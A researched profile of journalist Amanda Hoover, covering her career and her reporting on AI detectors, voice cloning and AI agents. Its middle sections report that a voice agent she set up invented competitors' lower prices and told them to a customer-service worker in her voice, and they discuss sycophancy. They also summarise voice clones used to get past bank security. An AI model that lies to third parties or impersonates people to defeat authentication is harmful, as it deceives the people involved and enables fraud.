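# Amanda Hoover: career and reporting on technology, work and AI

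## Who is Amanda Hoover, and how did she come to cover technology?

Amanda Hoover is an American journalist who writes about technology, work and artificial intelligence. She first covered breaking news in Boston, then state government and the cannabis industry in New Jersey. Around autumn 2021, she began covering technology at Morning Brew, a publisher of business newsletters. Wired magazine hired her a year later, and in September 2024 she became a senior correspondent at Business Insider, a news site in the Axel Springer publishing group.

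It is unconfirmed whether she still holds that post in December 2026. Business Insider announced layoffs on 2 December, the third round of the year according to *Business Insider Hit With 3rd Round of Layoffs This Year* (Katz, 2026). The next day, *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company was cutting about a quarter of its staff. *Business Insider layoffs* (Roush, 2026) reprinted the memos to employees. In one of them, the chief executive, Christian Baesler, blamed less reliable traffic from search engines and social platforms, and AI products that answer more questions without a visit to the site.

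Baesler's plan splits the newsroom into two groups, Depth and Reach. Depth will run specialist "franchises" built around named journalists and will continue to cover technology, while Reach will handle breaking news, personal essays and first-person stories. Hoover is not among the franchise leads in Baesler's memo, but this means little because the memo names only about ten of them. Roush (2026) reported in *Senior correspondent Notopoulous among the BI layoffs* that Katie Notopoulos, another senior correspondent, who wrote about business, technology and culture, lost her job that day. This is a more worrying sign because Notopoulos shared Hoover's rank and subject, but it doesn't establish what happened to Hoover.

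She was still writing for the site in the spring. AI Foundation's notice *I Built an Agent to Do My Job* (2026) gives 1 May as the date of her story about building an AI agent (a system that takes a goal and carries out the steps towards it) to do her job. The notice credits "a Business Insider reporter" without naming her.

### Northeastern and the Boston newsrooms

Most of the public information about Hoover's early career comes from Talking Biz News, a trade site that tracks business journalists' job changes. It published a notice each time she moved, first to Morning Brew, then to Wired, then to Business Insider. All three notices summarize her earlier jobs in nearly the same words, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the summary is accurate.

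The other main source, Qwoted's *Amanda Hoover*, is a press profile on a service that connects journalists with people to interview. Its heading lists her as a senior correspondent at Business Insider, but the text underneath still places her at Wired, apparently because only the heading was updated. The profile is therefore usable for her past but a poor guide to her present. Its list of the topics she "writes most on" is worse, because it includes real estate, coworking and venture capital and would make a reader new to her work think she covers property. The list may well come from a very small sample, since the only dated article on the page is a May 2024 Wired story about Adam Neumann's failed attempt to buy back WeWork, the office-rental company.

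The two accounts of Hoover's education are consistent. She has a bachelor's degree in journalism from Northeastern University in Boston, and according to Qwoted she also studied political science and international affairs and spent a summer reporting from Madrid. As a student she edited for The Huntington News, a campus newspaper, and Tastemakers, a music magazine. Neither account includes a graduation year. According to the profile, she started as a journalist in 2012, which may well include student work.

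Her first professional jobs were also in Boston. She interned at Boston Magazine and covered breaking crime stories for the metro section of The Boston Globe. She also worked as a weekend reporter covering political events, academics and protests, probably for the Globe too, although the wording of the notices is ambiguous. At The Christian Science Monitor, a national news organization based in the city, she wrote for the "rapid response team". The notices don't include dates for any of these jobs, and their order is unclear.

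The jobs were all fast-paced and varied, but none gave her a beat, meaning a subject or institution that a reporter covers regularly. She later got one in New Jersey.

### The cannabis beat in New Jersey

Hoover's next employer was NJ Advance Media, the company behind the news site NJ.com and the newspaper The Star-Ledger. The trade notices describe her only as a reporter there, while according to Qwoted, she covered state government for The Star-Ledger. Her start date is not public, but she was covering the cannabis industry by February 2021. Amaris Castillo interviewed her and several of her competitors about that work for Poynter (2021), a nonprofit institute that trains journalists and reports on the press.

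The story they were all following had run for more than three years, since Governor Phil Murphy took office promising to legalize marijuana. In November 2020 New Jersey's voters approved a constitutional amendment allowing adults 21 and over to possess, buy and use it. Legislators still had to pass a law to put the amendment into effect, and a fight over how to treat underage possession then delayed Murphy's signature. He signed three bills on 22 February 2021, making New Jersey the thirteenth state to legalize the drug for recreational use.

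Hoover covered the signing from her bedroom because reporters were working remotely during the pandemic. The deadline for Murphy to act passed, and she had to call her sources to find out whether he had signed. "That was a wild day," she told Poynter. The legislation had stalled and restarted so often, she said, that "nothing was a home run, ever." The episode shows that statehouse reporting required her to have sources inside the process who would take her calls, and to use some caution before reporting that something was final.

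Alongside the daily coverage, Hoover wrote for NJ Cannabis Insider, a weekly subscription product from NJ.com that offered analysis from a team of cannabis reporters and access to networking events and conferences. Hoover said that she and her colleagues tried to "focus on diversity and representation" when choosing whom to interview and planning events, though Castillo did not check this against their coverage. Jelani Gibson, who had joined in January as the publication's content lead, similarly complained that reporters too often wrote about cannabis business and regulation without discussing social justice.

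In the interview, Hoover returned to the subject of who had been harmed by prohibition. She had reported that police were still arresting people over marijuana, and she said that those arrested were disproportionately Black. She also described a push to send tax revenue from legal sales to communities damaged by the drug war, which she expected to become a large part of the story. Of the new law's commitments to social and racial equity, she said, "I'm really interested to see if they honor those."

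Hoover's interest in the equity promises was fairly common among reporters on the beat. Mike Davis of the Asbury Park Press, another New Jersey paper, told Castillo that he too would be watching how the "social justice" provisions worked out. Sam Sutton of Politico had a more basic concern, that the state had passed its laws but did not yet have a legal market. Hoover had little time to pursue the subject, because she left for Morning Brew within about seven months of the interview.

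### Morning Brew and the turn to technology

Hoover joined Morning Brew as a technology reporter around October 2021. The Talking Biz News notice of the move is undated, but Roush (2022), in *Wired hires Morning Brew's Hoover*, wrote on 24 October 2022 that she had been there "for the past year". None of the notices gives a reason for her change of subject.

In June 2022 Morning Brew published her feature on sexual harassment in the metaverse, then a common name for three-dimensional virtual worlds where people meet through avatars, digital figures that represent them. Facebook had made the idea widely known when it renamed itself Meta the previous autumn.

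Hoover began with Nina Jane Patel, who had put on a virtual reality headset and entered Horizon Venues, one of Meta's virtual worlds, as a cartoonlike version of herself. In less than a minute, a group of male avatars surrounded her avatar, groped it and took photographs. Patel had written in an online post in December 2021 that she "froze" and that it happened too fast for her even to think of switching on the safety barrier.

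Hoover wrote that this kind of harassment was not new, since social media had always been full of abuse aimed at women. But she argued that virtual reality brought users closer to their digital selves. A user sees hands reach for a body that stands where their own body is, and the realism that designers have worked hard to create, and that sells the product, also makes the abuse worse. Hoover quoted Michael Bugeja, who teaches media ethics and technology at Iowa State University, as saying that technology able to make digital life feel real had "exacerbated the impact of sexual misconduct in a metaverse." This is an expert's judgment, not a measurement, but it fits what Patel reported. Hoover also argued that large technology firms had long ignored the groups most exposed to online harassment, and that developers were again ignoring the problem or playing it down.

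She then turned to haptic technology, which imitates the sense of touch. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had recently built a headset attachment that directs ultrasound at the mouth, so that a wearer could feel raindrops, spiders or the stream of a water fountain on the lips. Hoover corrected headlines about people soon being able to kiss in the metaverse. She wrote that this was not yet true, although developers were looking for ways to imitate intimate touch. A company called Teslasuit had made a full-body suit, similar to a wetsuit, that could reproduce the feeling of a bullet or a hug, which Hoover added might be unwanted.

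Hoover asked of virtual reality what she had earlier asked of New Jersey's cannabis law: whether something promoted as a fresh start would repeat the harms of what came before it. Two pieces are limited evidence, but they suggest that she brought this approach from her statehouse reporting to a new subject. She was already covering artificial intelligence by then, and the same newsletter included her short note on whether a chatbot could be sentient.

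### Wired and Business Insider

Hoover joined Wired as a reporter in October 2022. Qwoted lists her as a general assignment staff writer there, meaning she had no fixed subject, while the notice of her next move describes her as "covering tech" at Wired. The two descriptions hardly conflict, since Wired mostly covers technology. Her stories there ranged from WeWork's bankruptcy to Turnitin's software for detecting AI writing in students' essays.

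Amanda Hoover's current or most recent job is senior correspondent covering technology at Business Insider, as Roush (2024) reported on 9 September 2024 in *Business Insider hires Hoover to cover tech*. The post is a little careless, placing her at Morning Brew "covering the some beat" (presumably "same"), but other sources confirm her title, including AlterNet's *'A tactic scammers are increasingly adopting'*, an article about her attempt to fool her own bank with an AI-generated voice.

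## What did she report on at Wired?

Only a few of the stories Hoover wrote as a general assignment writer at Wired are clearly documented, and they don't point to a specialty. The best documented is an April 2024 story about AI writing in student papers.

### Airbnb and WeWork

In autumn 2023 Hoover reported on the effects of New York City's crackdown on short-term rentals. Local Law 18, which took effect that September, requires hosts on Airbnb and similar sites to register with the city and live in the property they rent out. It also limits each booking to two guests. Airbnb called it a de facto ban. The company's New York listings fell from more than 22,000 in August to just over 3,000 in October, according to Marketplace's *As New York cracks down on rentals, Airbnb hosts go underground* (2023), a radio interview with Hoover.

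She had found that some of the trade had moved to other sites. Visitors were asking for rooms in Facebook groups, and hosts on Craigslist were writing, "This is not a sublet, this is an Airbnb." Others used Houfy, a site that connects guests with hosts but doesn't process payments. Hoover was mainly concerned with the protections guests lost. Airbnb's checks were imperfect, she said, but a booking there came with some insurance and the chance of a refund. Someone who sends money to a stranger on Craigslist may arrive to find there is no apartment.

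She was cautious about the larger claims on both sides. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had predicted that rents would rise because ordinary New Yorkers depended on hosting to pay theirs. Hoover replied that she had seen anecdotes but little hard data. Some hosts did rely on the income, while others leased apartments only to list them, and a few of those said they made $50,000 a month. She also doubted that the law would make housing much more affordable, since about 18,000 lost listings is a small number in a city of 8 million. That comparison is a bit unfair to the law's supporters, because the number of available apartments is what matters to someone looking for a home.

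In a business story on 3 May 2024, Hoover covered Adam Neumann's attempt to buy WeWork back out of bankruptcy, after the company ousted him as chief executive in 2019. That Monday, a court had approved a different plan with $450 million in new financing, and Hoover wrote that Neumann's bid had "essentially ended". In her headline, she asked whether he would now compete with WeWork through Flow, his residential property company.

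On 9 May Neumann told a conference that the process "is not over" and called the approved plan "definitely unfeasible", according to Bloomberg's *Adam Neumann Says Bid Process to Restructure WeWork ‘Not Over’* (2024). He imagined combining WeWork's offices and Flow's apartments in one company, which was closer to a merger than to the rivalry in Hoover's headline. By 28 May he had given up, as Sloan reported in *Deflated ‘unicorn’ CEO Adam Neumann surrenders after judge kills his attempt* (2024), and Hoover's judgment had held up.

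### The helpline chatbot

Among the stories with any evidence behind them, her closest to a labor story was *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice*. *Preventing Another Tessa* (Reddy and Reddy, 2025), a paper on safety filters for health chatbots, credits it to "Hoover, A." in 2023. The paper doesn't name the outlet, but she was at Wired throughout that year, so the story is probably hers.

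It concerned the National Eating Disorders Association, which ran a helpline with human staff. In February 2022 the association added Tessa, a scripted chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. The helpline's staff won a union election in March 2023, and two weeks later the association told them it would close the helpline and move its services to Tessa around 1 June. CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* also places the decision after the union vote, though the association denied that the two were connected.

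On 29 May, the activist Sharon Maxwell posted evidence that Tessa was recommending calorie deficits and weekly weigh-ins, advice that can harm people with eating disorders. The association suspended the chatbot the next day and said it had not programmed those responses. Reddy and Reddy infer that someone changed the chatbot's content, or a vendor updated it, without rigorous review.

One probable labor story is not enough to call Hoover a labor reporter. She also has no confirmed Wired story on internet culture, unless coverage of Facebook groups for illegal rentals counts.

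### Counting AI-written papers

The April 2024 story was about Turnitin, a company whose software checks student work for plagiarism. Slashdot's *Students Are Likely Writing Millions of Papers With AI* (2024), a post on a technology discussion site, reproduced the story's opening. Hoover reported that over the previous year students had submitted more than 22 million papers that "may have used generative AI", software that produces text, images or sound on request.

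The number came from Turnitin's AI-writing detector, which estimates how much of a paper AI wrote. Developers train such detectors on large amounts of human and AI writing so that they can pick up differences between the two, as Prothero (2024) explained in *New Data Reveal How Many Students Are Using AI to Cheat*, written for the trade newspaper Education Week. Turnitin trained its detector on student papers it already had and on AI-generated texts. For each new paper, the detector gives an overall percentage and highlights the suspect sentences. The percentage is an inference from style, because the detector has no information about how the student wrote the paper.

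Hoover's figures match the press release from Turnitin (2024), which covers April 2023, when the detector launched, to 21 March 2024. Turnitin reviewed more than 200 million papers in that time. By the detector's estimate, about 11 percent of them, or 22 million, contained at least 20 percent AI writing, and about 3 percent, or 6 million, contained at least 80 percent.

Hoover wrote that the papers "may" have AI writing in them, which is more careful than Turnitin's "have" and better, because the count is only the output of a product that Turnitin sells. She was slightly less precise about the threshold, writing of AI language in "20 percent" of a paper's content where Turnitin had specified 20 percent or more.

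The 22 million papers can't all be counted as cheating, because Turnitin (2023) said in an earlier update that its numbers included assignments for which teachers had allowed or even required AI. Patti West-Smith, a Turnitin executive, was not especially worried about papers near the 20 percent mark. In Tech & Learning's *How Often Are Students Submitting AI Papers?*, she said that those students might have wanted help with their English, or used AI for research without knowing that they should cite it. She thought that above 80 percent, AI was replacing "the student's own thinking". The 6 million papers in that group are therefore a better, though still rough, guide to misuse.

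### How many flags could be wrong?

Hoover also reported Turnitin's claim that its detector had a false positive rate of less than 1 percent on full documents. *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*, by Turnitin's chief product officer, Chechitelli, defines a false positive as a paper written entirely by a human that the detector identifies as AI-generated. The claim applies only to papers that score above 20 percent. Turnitin supported it with a test on 800,000 pieces of academic writing from before ChatGPT.

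If humans had written all 200 million papers that Turnitin reviewed, wrongly flagging even 1 percent would have affected 2 million papers.

This is an upper limit, and Turnitin's own numbers lower it slightly. The detector left about 178 million papers unflagged. If it correctly passes 99 percent of human-written papers, there were at most about 180 million of them (178 million divided by 0.99), and it wrongly flagged 1 percent of those, or 1.8 million. So at most about one in twelve of the 22 million flags was wrong. If the true error rate was half a percent, the share drops to about one in twenty-five.

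The chance that a particular flag is wrong depends heavily on how many students used AI. Suppose 1,000 students hand in essays, ten of them used AI, and the detector catches all ten. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 990 honest students, or about ten, then about half of the flagged students are innocent. If 200 students used AI and the same detector catches them all, it wrongly flags only about eight, or 4 percent of the flagged students.

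Turnitin also reported that about 4 percent of the sentences it highlighted as AI-written were human work. Just over half of those sentences were directly beside real AI text. The 4 percent figure is easy to misread because Turnitin's error rate for documents is instead a share of all human-written documents.

All these measurements are Turnitin's own. Within seven weeks of the launch, the company found that results in real use differed from those in its lab. It doubled the minimum length of a paper to 300 words and changed how it treated opening and closing sentences, where mistakes were more common. It also put an asterisk beside scores under 20 percent to mark them as less reliable.

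### The same data in Education Week

Two weeks after Hoover's story, Prothero drew a calmer conclusion from the same release, that AI cheating "may not be as bad as educators think it is." Chechitelli told her that the rates had hardly changed since the previous summer, saying, "We hit a steady state." The earlier numbers support this. The May 2023 figures below come from Turnitin's update, and the June figures come from THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates for 65M Papers Illustrate Pervasiveness in Student Work* (2023). The paper counts in brackets are approximate.

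| Period, from the April 2023 launch to | Papers reviewed | At least 20% AI writing | At least 80% AI writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2023 | 38.5 million | 9.6% (3.7 million) | 3.5% (1.3 million) |
| 30 June 2023 | 65 million | 10.3% (6.7 million) | 3.3% (2.1 million) |
| 21 March 2024 | 200 million | 11% (22 million) | 3% (6 million) |

Between June 2023 and March 2024, the number of flagged papers more than tripled, almost entirely because Turnitin had reviewed three times as many papers. The number was a running total, so it would have kept growing even if students had started to use AI less.

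The 11 percent figure could also mislead in the other direction, because it is an average over the whole period and a low rate in the early months could hide a surge in the later ones. Subtracting the June 2023 figures from those for March 2024 gives a rough check. In those nine months, Turnitin reviewed about 135 million papers and flagged about 15 million, or a little over 11 percent, so its detector did not pick up a surge.

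Prothero also cited a Stanford survey of students at 40 high schools. Between 60 and 70 percent had admitted to cheating in the years before ChatGPT, and the share was the same in 2023. The steady share doesn't rule out a switch from old cheating methods to new ones, but West-Smith said that Turnitin was finding just as much copied text as before, which counts against a large switch.

Hoover's total and Prothero's trend are both accurate. The total gives an idea of how many papers teachers may have to ask questions about. It can't show whether AI writing is spreading, though a reader who sees only "22 million" could easily assume that it is. The trend corrects that impression, but the word "steady" can make one paper in nine sound minor.

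Accusations, meanwhile, increased. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, 63 percent of middle and high school teachers said students had got in trouble over alleged AI use in 2023–24, up from 48 percent the year before. The share of teachers using detectors also rose substantially, to 68 percent. Tara Nattrass of ISTE+ASCD, an education nonprofit, advised schools against using detectors at all. She told Prothero that they were too unreliable and that a false accusation could be devastating for a student.

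### Evidence from 2026

More recent evidence from one group of students looks very different from the "steady state" of 2024. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to a US master's program in public policy. They ran the essays through GPTZero, a rival to Turnitin's detector, and counted only those it classed with high confidence as mainly AI-written. In the 2025 admissions cycle, 56 percent of applicants submitted at least one such essay, although the program prohibited AI use. The share had risen by around 20 percentage points a year since 2023.

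The 56 percent figure can't be compared directly with Turnitin's 3 percent to measure growth in AI writing. Each applicant submitted five essays and was counted if any one was flagged, whereas Turnitin counted individual papers. Applicants to a competitive program also have different reasons to use AI than students doing coursework. The steep rise within the same program is better evidence that habits have changed.

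The study also found that GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three cycles before ChatGPT, when almost any flag would have been a false positive. Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate for international applicants, although critics have long worried that detectors are especially likely to misjudge people writing in a second language.

Turnitin's own detector did well on the same point in a smaller test. Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University, who also founded an AI company, tested it on 81 essays with known amounts of AI text, and it flagged none of the fully human ones, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026). With so few essays, though, a detector with a 1 percent error rate would probably have made no mistakes either.

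Atamhenwan's results for mixed essays were worse. When AI had written between 15 and 40 percent of the words, Turnitin's score was often too high, and when AI had written 70 percent or more, it was consistently too low. If the 2024 version had the same fault, some of the 22 million papers Hoover reported contained less than 20 percent AI writing, and the 6 million figure was too low. Josh Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, replied that scores did rise with the amount of AI text and that real submissions might give different results. He added that the company accepts missing some AI writing to avoid unfounded accusations, and that it no longer reports scores under 20 percent.

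Turnitin has always told teachers to weigh a score against their own judgment, but that judgment is not very reliable either. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate how likely it was that AI had written each of a set of essays. At their level of accuracy, an officer shown one AI essay and one human essay would pick out the AI one about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. The researchers used GPTZero's results to determine which essays were AI-written, so even the 70 percent figure depends on software.

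## What has she written about AI in her own name?

Hoover's earliest known signed piece about AI is a short note in a Morning Brew newsletter from June 2022. The week before, Google engineer Blake Lemoine had claimed that LaMDA, the company's chatbot, was sentient and might therefore have rights. Others at Google and experts elsewhere mostly dismissed the claim, especially after Lemoine said he had drawn on his religious beliefs. He wrote on Twitter, "Who am I to tell God where he can and can't put souls?"

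### The note on LaMDA

Hoover agreed with the skeptics, writing that a convincing imitation of sentience is "vastly different" from the real thing, but she focused on why people confuse the two. Chatbots were getting better at human speech, and people readily give personalities to objects, such as a favorite stuffed animal. The impression of sentience is even harder to shake when the bot itself claims to be a person. "Perhaps it doesn't matter if a bot is actually sentient," she wrote, because what matters is how people perceive it. She thought the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system, got this right.

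Hoover focused on what people would do with AI's suggestions. She briefly set aside the prospect of a robot uprising, without arguing against it. She wrote that people already preferred software's recommendations to another person's for some decisions, and that they tended to find AI-generated faces more trustworthy than real ones. This trust worried her because AI reflects society's racial and gender biases.

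Her argument holds for chatbots' influence on people, since someone who believes that a chatbot cares about them may follow its advice whether or not it feels anything. But it doesn't answer Lemoine, who was asking about rights. Users' beliefs don't determine whether a chatbot can suffer, and if it could, mistreating it would be wrong whatever they thought. Hoover also described the imitation of sentience as showing "perception and knowledge". In debates about rights, sentience usually means the capacity to have experiences, such as pain, and a chess program can show plenty of knowledge without anyone thinking that it feels anything.

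Hoover ended the note by writing, "For most people, AI is a fun retreat." Her examples were an image generator that could put Nosferatu on a drag show and a bot that ruled on readers' personal disputes. She thought AI was "not ready for the big, existential unknowns" and that its output was only as good as its input.

This description was reasonable in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT, but much of it is now out of date. By mid-2026 AI systems could hack into companies on their own and had disproved an 87-year-old mathematical conjecture. *How much of my boss's job can AI do?*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, mentions both. The disproof was not in the training data, so Hoover's rule about input no longer describes the limits of what AI can produce, though it still holds as a warning about bias. The phrase "fun retreat" was out of date even sooner, and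 by 2025 Hoover herself was writing about AI as a tool for bank fraud.

### Calling the bank

That year, for Business Insider, she tried to fool her own bank with an AI-generated voice. The software could not hold a conversation, so she had to guess what the bank's representative would ask, generate every sentence in advance, save each one as an audio file and play the right one quickly enough to sound natural. Some recordings contained her debit card number and the last four digits of her Social Security number, which criminals can often buy online. Others were requests to change her PIN or email address, or small talk such as "I'm doing well today, how are you?"

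The voice obtained Hoover's account balance but failed to change the PIN or the email address. AlterNet wrote "It almost worked", which overstates the result. Hoover was unsure whether the bank had noticed anything odd.

Both parts of the result are hard to interpret. Her bank apparently doesn't let customers change such details by phone, in which case it would have refused the real Amanda Hoover too. And since the caller gave the correct card and Social Security numbers, the representative might have read out the balance to almost any voice. To find out whether sounding like her made a difference, Hoover would have needed a second call with the same numbers and a voice nothing like hers. The test does show that a person on the phone may treat a caller with a generated voice as an ordinary customer. This matters mainly because the software is cheap enough for criminals to try this on a great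 many accounts.

Joseph Cox of Vice had got a clearer result in 2023. He uploaded five minutes of his recorded speech to a free service from the company ElevenLabs and made some adjustments, such as having the AI read a longer text so that the rhythm sounded more natural. The result was a voice clone, synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. It got him past security at Lloyds Bank in Britain, which was using software to recognize customers by their voices, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*.

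Hoover also asked several of the largest US banks how they detect deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people). Some didn't reply, Citi declined to give details and JPMorgan Chase sent a general statement about investing in security. To show how hard detection is, she pointed out that OpenAI had withdrawn its AI-writing detector in 2023 because it was too inaccurate. The comparison is loose because a recording, unlike plain text, can contain acoustic traces of the software that made it.

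The threat she described has grown since. Synthetic-voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024, and voice fraud in banking rose by roughly another 30 percent in 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026), a trade magazine for American bankers. The twentyfold rise probably started from a low base, because only about one call in 750 was suspected of being fraudulent in that period. In December 2025 the deepfake researcher Siwei Lyu argued in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (2025) that voice cloning had crossed the "indistinguishable threshold", a phrase from the article's headline.

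If Lyu is right, listening for signs that a voice is fake is no longer much protection. The best advice in Hoover's story works even when the voice sounds real. Citi suggested hanging up and calling the number printed on the bank card. When a caller imitated Ferrari's chief executive, another executive at the company exposed the caller by asking which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier. Hoover's own suggestion, to limit what one shares on social media, is harder for some people to follow than for others, and for her next experiment she cloned her own voice from a radio interview.

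### Arguing with an internet provider

After the bank test, Business Insider published *I made a voice agent to call my internet provider* (2025). The copy in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures and harms, has no byline, but the writer mentions having tried "a similar experiment with my bank" six months earlier, so the story is almost certainly Hoover's.

This time she used an AI agent, so she didn't have to choose every sentence herself. In a typical voice agent, one program turns the other speaker's words into text, a language model writes a reply that fits its instructions, and a voice generator reads the reply aloud, repeating until somebody ends the call. Hoover spent about an hour beforehand cloning her voice, entering her account details and setting the agent's personality. She compared it to inventing a character with a few boundaries and setting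 it loose.

Hoover's internet bill had gone up by about $15 a month over the summer, so she had the agent try to get it lowered and programmed it to be impatient. For five minutes it argued with a customer service representative, repeating what the representative had just said, expressing disappointment and threatening to cancel. The representative showed no sign of suspecting a machine, but didn't lower the price, because the company doesn't match competitors' rates and Hoover's introductory offer had ended. When the agent asked for a transfer to someone with more authority, Hoover ended the call because she was afraid the agent might cancel her service.

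The agent also made up lower prices from competing companies, which deserves more attention than Hoover gave it. A customer who invents a rival offer is lying, and here the agent told that lie to a worker in Hoover's voice, although she had only wanted a cheaper bill. She did write that the bossy tone made her cringe and feel sorry for the person at the other end. She concluded that she would "rather call for myself and ask nicely."

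Hoover used the call to introduce a larger claim, that companies and customers may be heading for an arms race in which each side's AI deals with the other's. Several people who supported the claim stood to gain from it. Brian Levin works for Reality Defender, which sells software for detecting AI-generated content and had helped Hoover set up her agent. Patrick Carroll runs ValidSoft, another detection company. Emily Fontaine heads venture capital at IBM, which has invested in Reality Defender. Hoover disclosed both the help and the investment.

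Daniel O'Sullivan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, expected customers to want AI agents for such chores and thought companies would eventually "have to get with the program." But he also expected that once calls took no effort, people would complain about small problems they now let go, and companies would have to check more calls for fraud. He thought companies might also lose the goodwill that a helpful employee can create. Matt Smallman, a specialist in call center security, added that somebody could flood a call center with agents as a hobby project, just to make a point.

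Hoover reported Gartner's prediction that AI agents would resolve 80 percent of common customer service issues by 2029, which could cut operating costs by 30 percent. She balanced this with a Gartner survey in which 85 percent of customer support leaders were using AI chatbots or interested in them, but only 11 percent said the investment had mostly or fully met expectations.

Reality Defender later retold the call in its marketing. Biometric Update's *The agentic caller always rings at scale* reports that in July 2026 Gabe Regan, a Reality Defender vice-president, cited the 80 percent forecast and added that many of those interactions would come from AI systems calling in. The forecast doesn't support this, because it is about how many problems AI will resolve for customers, not how many customers will have an agent make the call. Hoover's experiment is evidence that one customer could do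 it in 2025, with a detection company's help.

### Amanda Bot

In the spring of 2026 Hoover gave an agent her own job. She built "Amanda Bot" from her past work and a clone of her voice, and set it to interview people, draft a story and deal with an editor. Reality Defender again advised her. According to the headline of her first-person account, the agent hung up on her boss.

AI Today, an online digest, says the experiment had "surprising wins and awkward failures" but doesn't describe any. According to AI Foundation, the agent reported and wrote a story, but its conversation was too stilted for real interviews. An agent can complete every step of an assignment and still do some too badly for a newspaper or website to rely on. Neither summary gives the number of interviews, the quality of the draft or the reason the call to her boss ended, so the experiment as summarized is weak evidence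 about how much of a reporter's work an agent could do.

Ben Colman, Reality Defender's chief executive, made the most specific criticism. "The agreeableness seemed more fake than the actual fake voice," he said, comparing the agent to a "Disney bot." He was describing sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter people and agree with them. It comes partly from training models on people's ratings, since people often rate agreeable answers highly. Colman's company sells protection against convincing fakes, so he is a little more credible when he calls one unconvincing than he would be when warning about them.

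Too much agreement is a particular problem in an interview. A reporter has to notice evasive answers and ask again, and a source who gets warm approval for a vague reply has no reason to improve it. Reporters also need sources who will keep taking their calls. Hoover had depended on such sources at the New Jersey statehouse, and an agent that hangs up on people could quickly lose their goodwill.

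By contrast, the agent that called the internet provider was rude, because Hoover had made it so, and would have stayed on the line indefinitely. An agent's manner is evidently easy to set before a call. Both agents seem to have had more trouble changing their manner during the conversation, or recognizing when it was over, than sounding human.

Amanda Bot's drafting was less of a departure from normal practice than its interviews and its dealings with an editor. In September 2025 the media newsletter Status reported that Business Insider had told its journalists they could use AI for first drafts, as long as they took responsibility for the final work.

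### Platformer's imitation of its editor

Platformer ran a similar test in mid-2026 and published far more detail. One of its writers used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to build an agent to imitate her boss, Casey Newton, the newsletter's founder. She supplied almost six years of Platformer posts, a record of every edit Newton had made to her articles, and nearly a year of the team's private chats. Claude turned this material into a style guide detailed enough to include Newton's average paragraph length.

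The first column, about layoffs at Microsoft, was mediocre and dwelt on whether AI had caused the cuts and on the exact wording of the company's statement. The writer then had Claude compare its draft with real Platformer columns and rewrite its own guidelines. One new guideline was to find the strongest real person who would dispute a column's verdict and present that person's argument fairly. Later drafts were more concrete, and Newton accepted the finished agent's first pitch. The agent broke down partway through writing the story, but with some help it produced what the writer considered "a pretty good column" about the White House's voluntary framework for AI safety.

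She counted about one factual error in every two columns and thought this was not much worse than a human writer's record, though she gave no human count. The agent did less well as an editor, with about 70 percent of its comments unhelpful, against roughly 5 percent of Newton's. It also objected when she called an angry post by the investor David Sacks a "dunk". She still found the other 30 percent worth having because they arrived so fast. That trade-off suits an experienced writer, who can tell the good comments from the bad ones, but a beginner might follow them all.

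Platformer seems to have got better results than Hoover, judging by summaries of her experiment, but its agent had an easier task. It worked in writing, among colleagues who knew it was an AI, and it didn't interview anyone. It could also learn from Newton's edits, which show his judgment in a way that finished articles can't. Platformer's writer expected humans to keep doing interviews, partly because its audience wants to watch Newton question chief executives in person. She took limited comfort from this because she wanted people to value her analysis for its quality, not merely because a human had written it.

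When she wrote about LaMDA, Hoover argued that people's perception of a bot determines its influence over them. The writer's experience with Claude also bears on this. She tried having Claude remind her to finish her work, as Newton does, but it made no difference, "because I don't care what an LLM thinks of me." An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind Claude and other chatbots. She didn't rule out that such models might be conscious, but she doubted that Claude enjoyed a joke as she did, and for her much of the point of joking was to amuse someone who was really there. Her perception of Claude weakened its influence over her, although she was happy to accept its corrections to her drafts.
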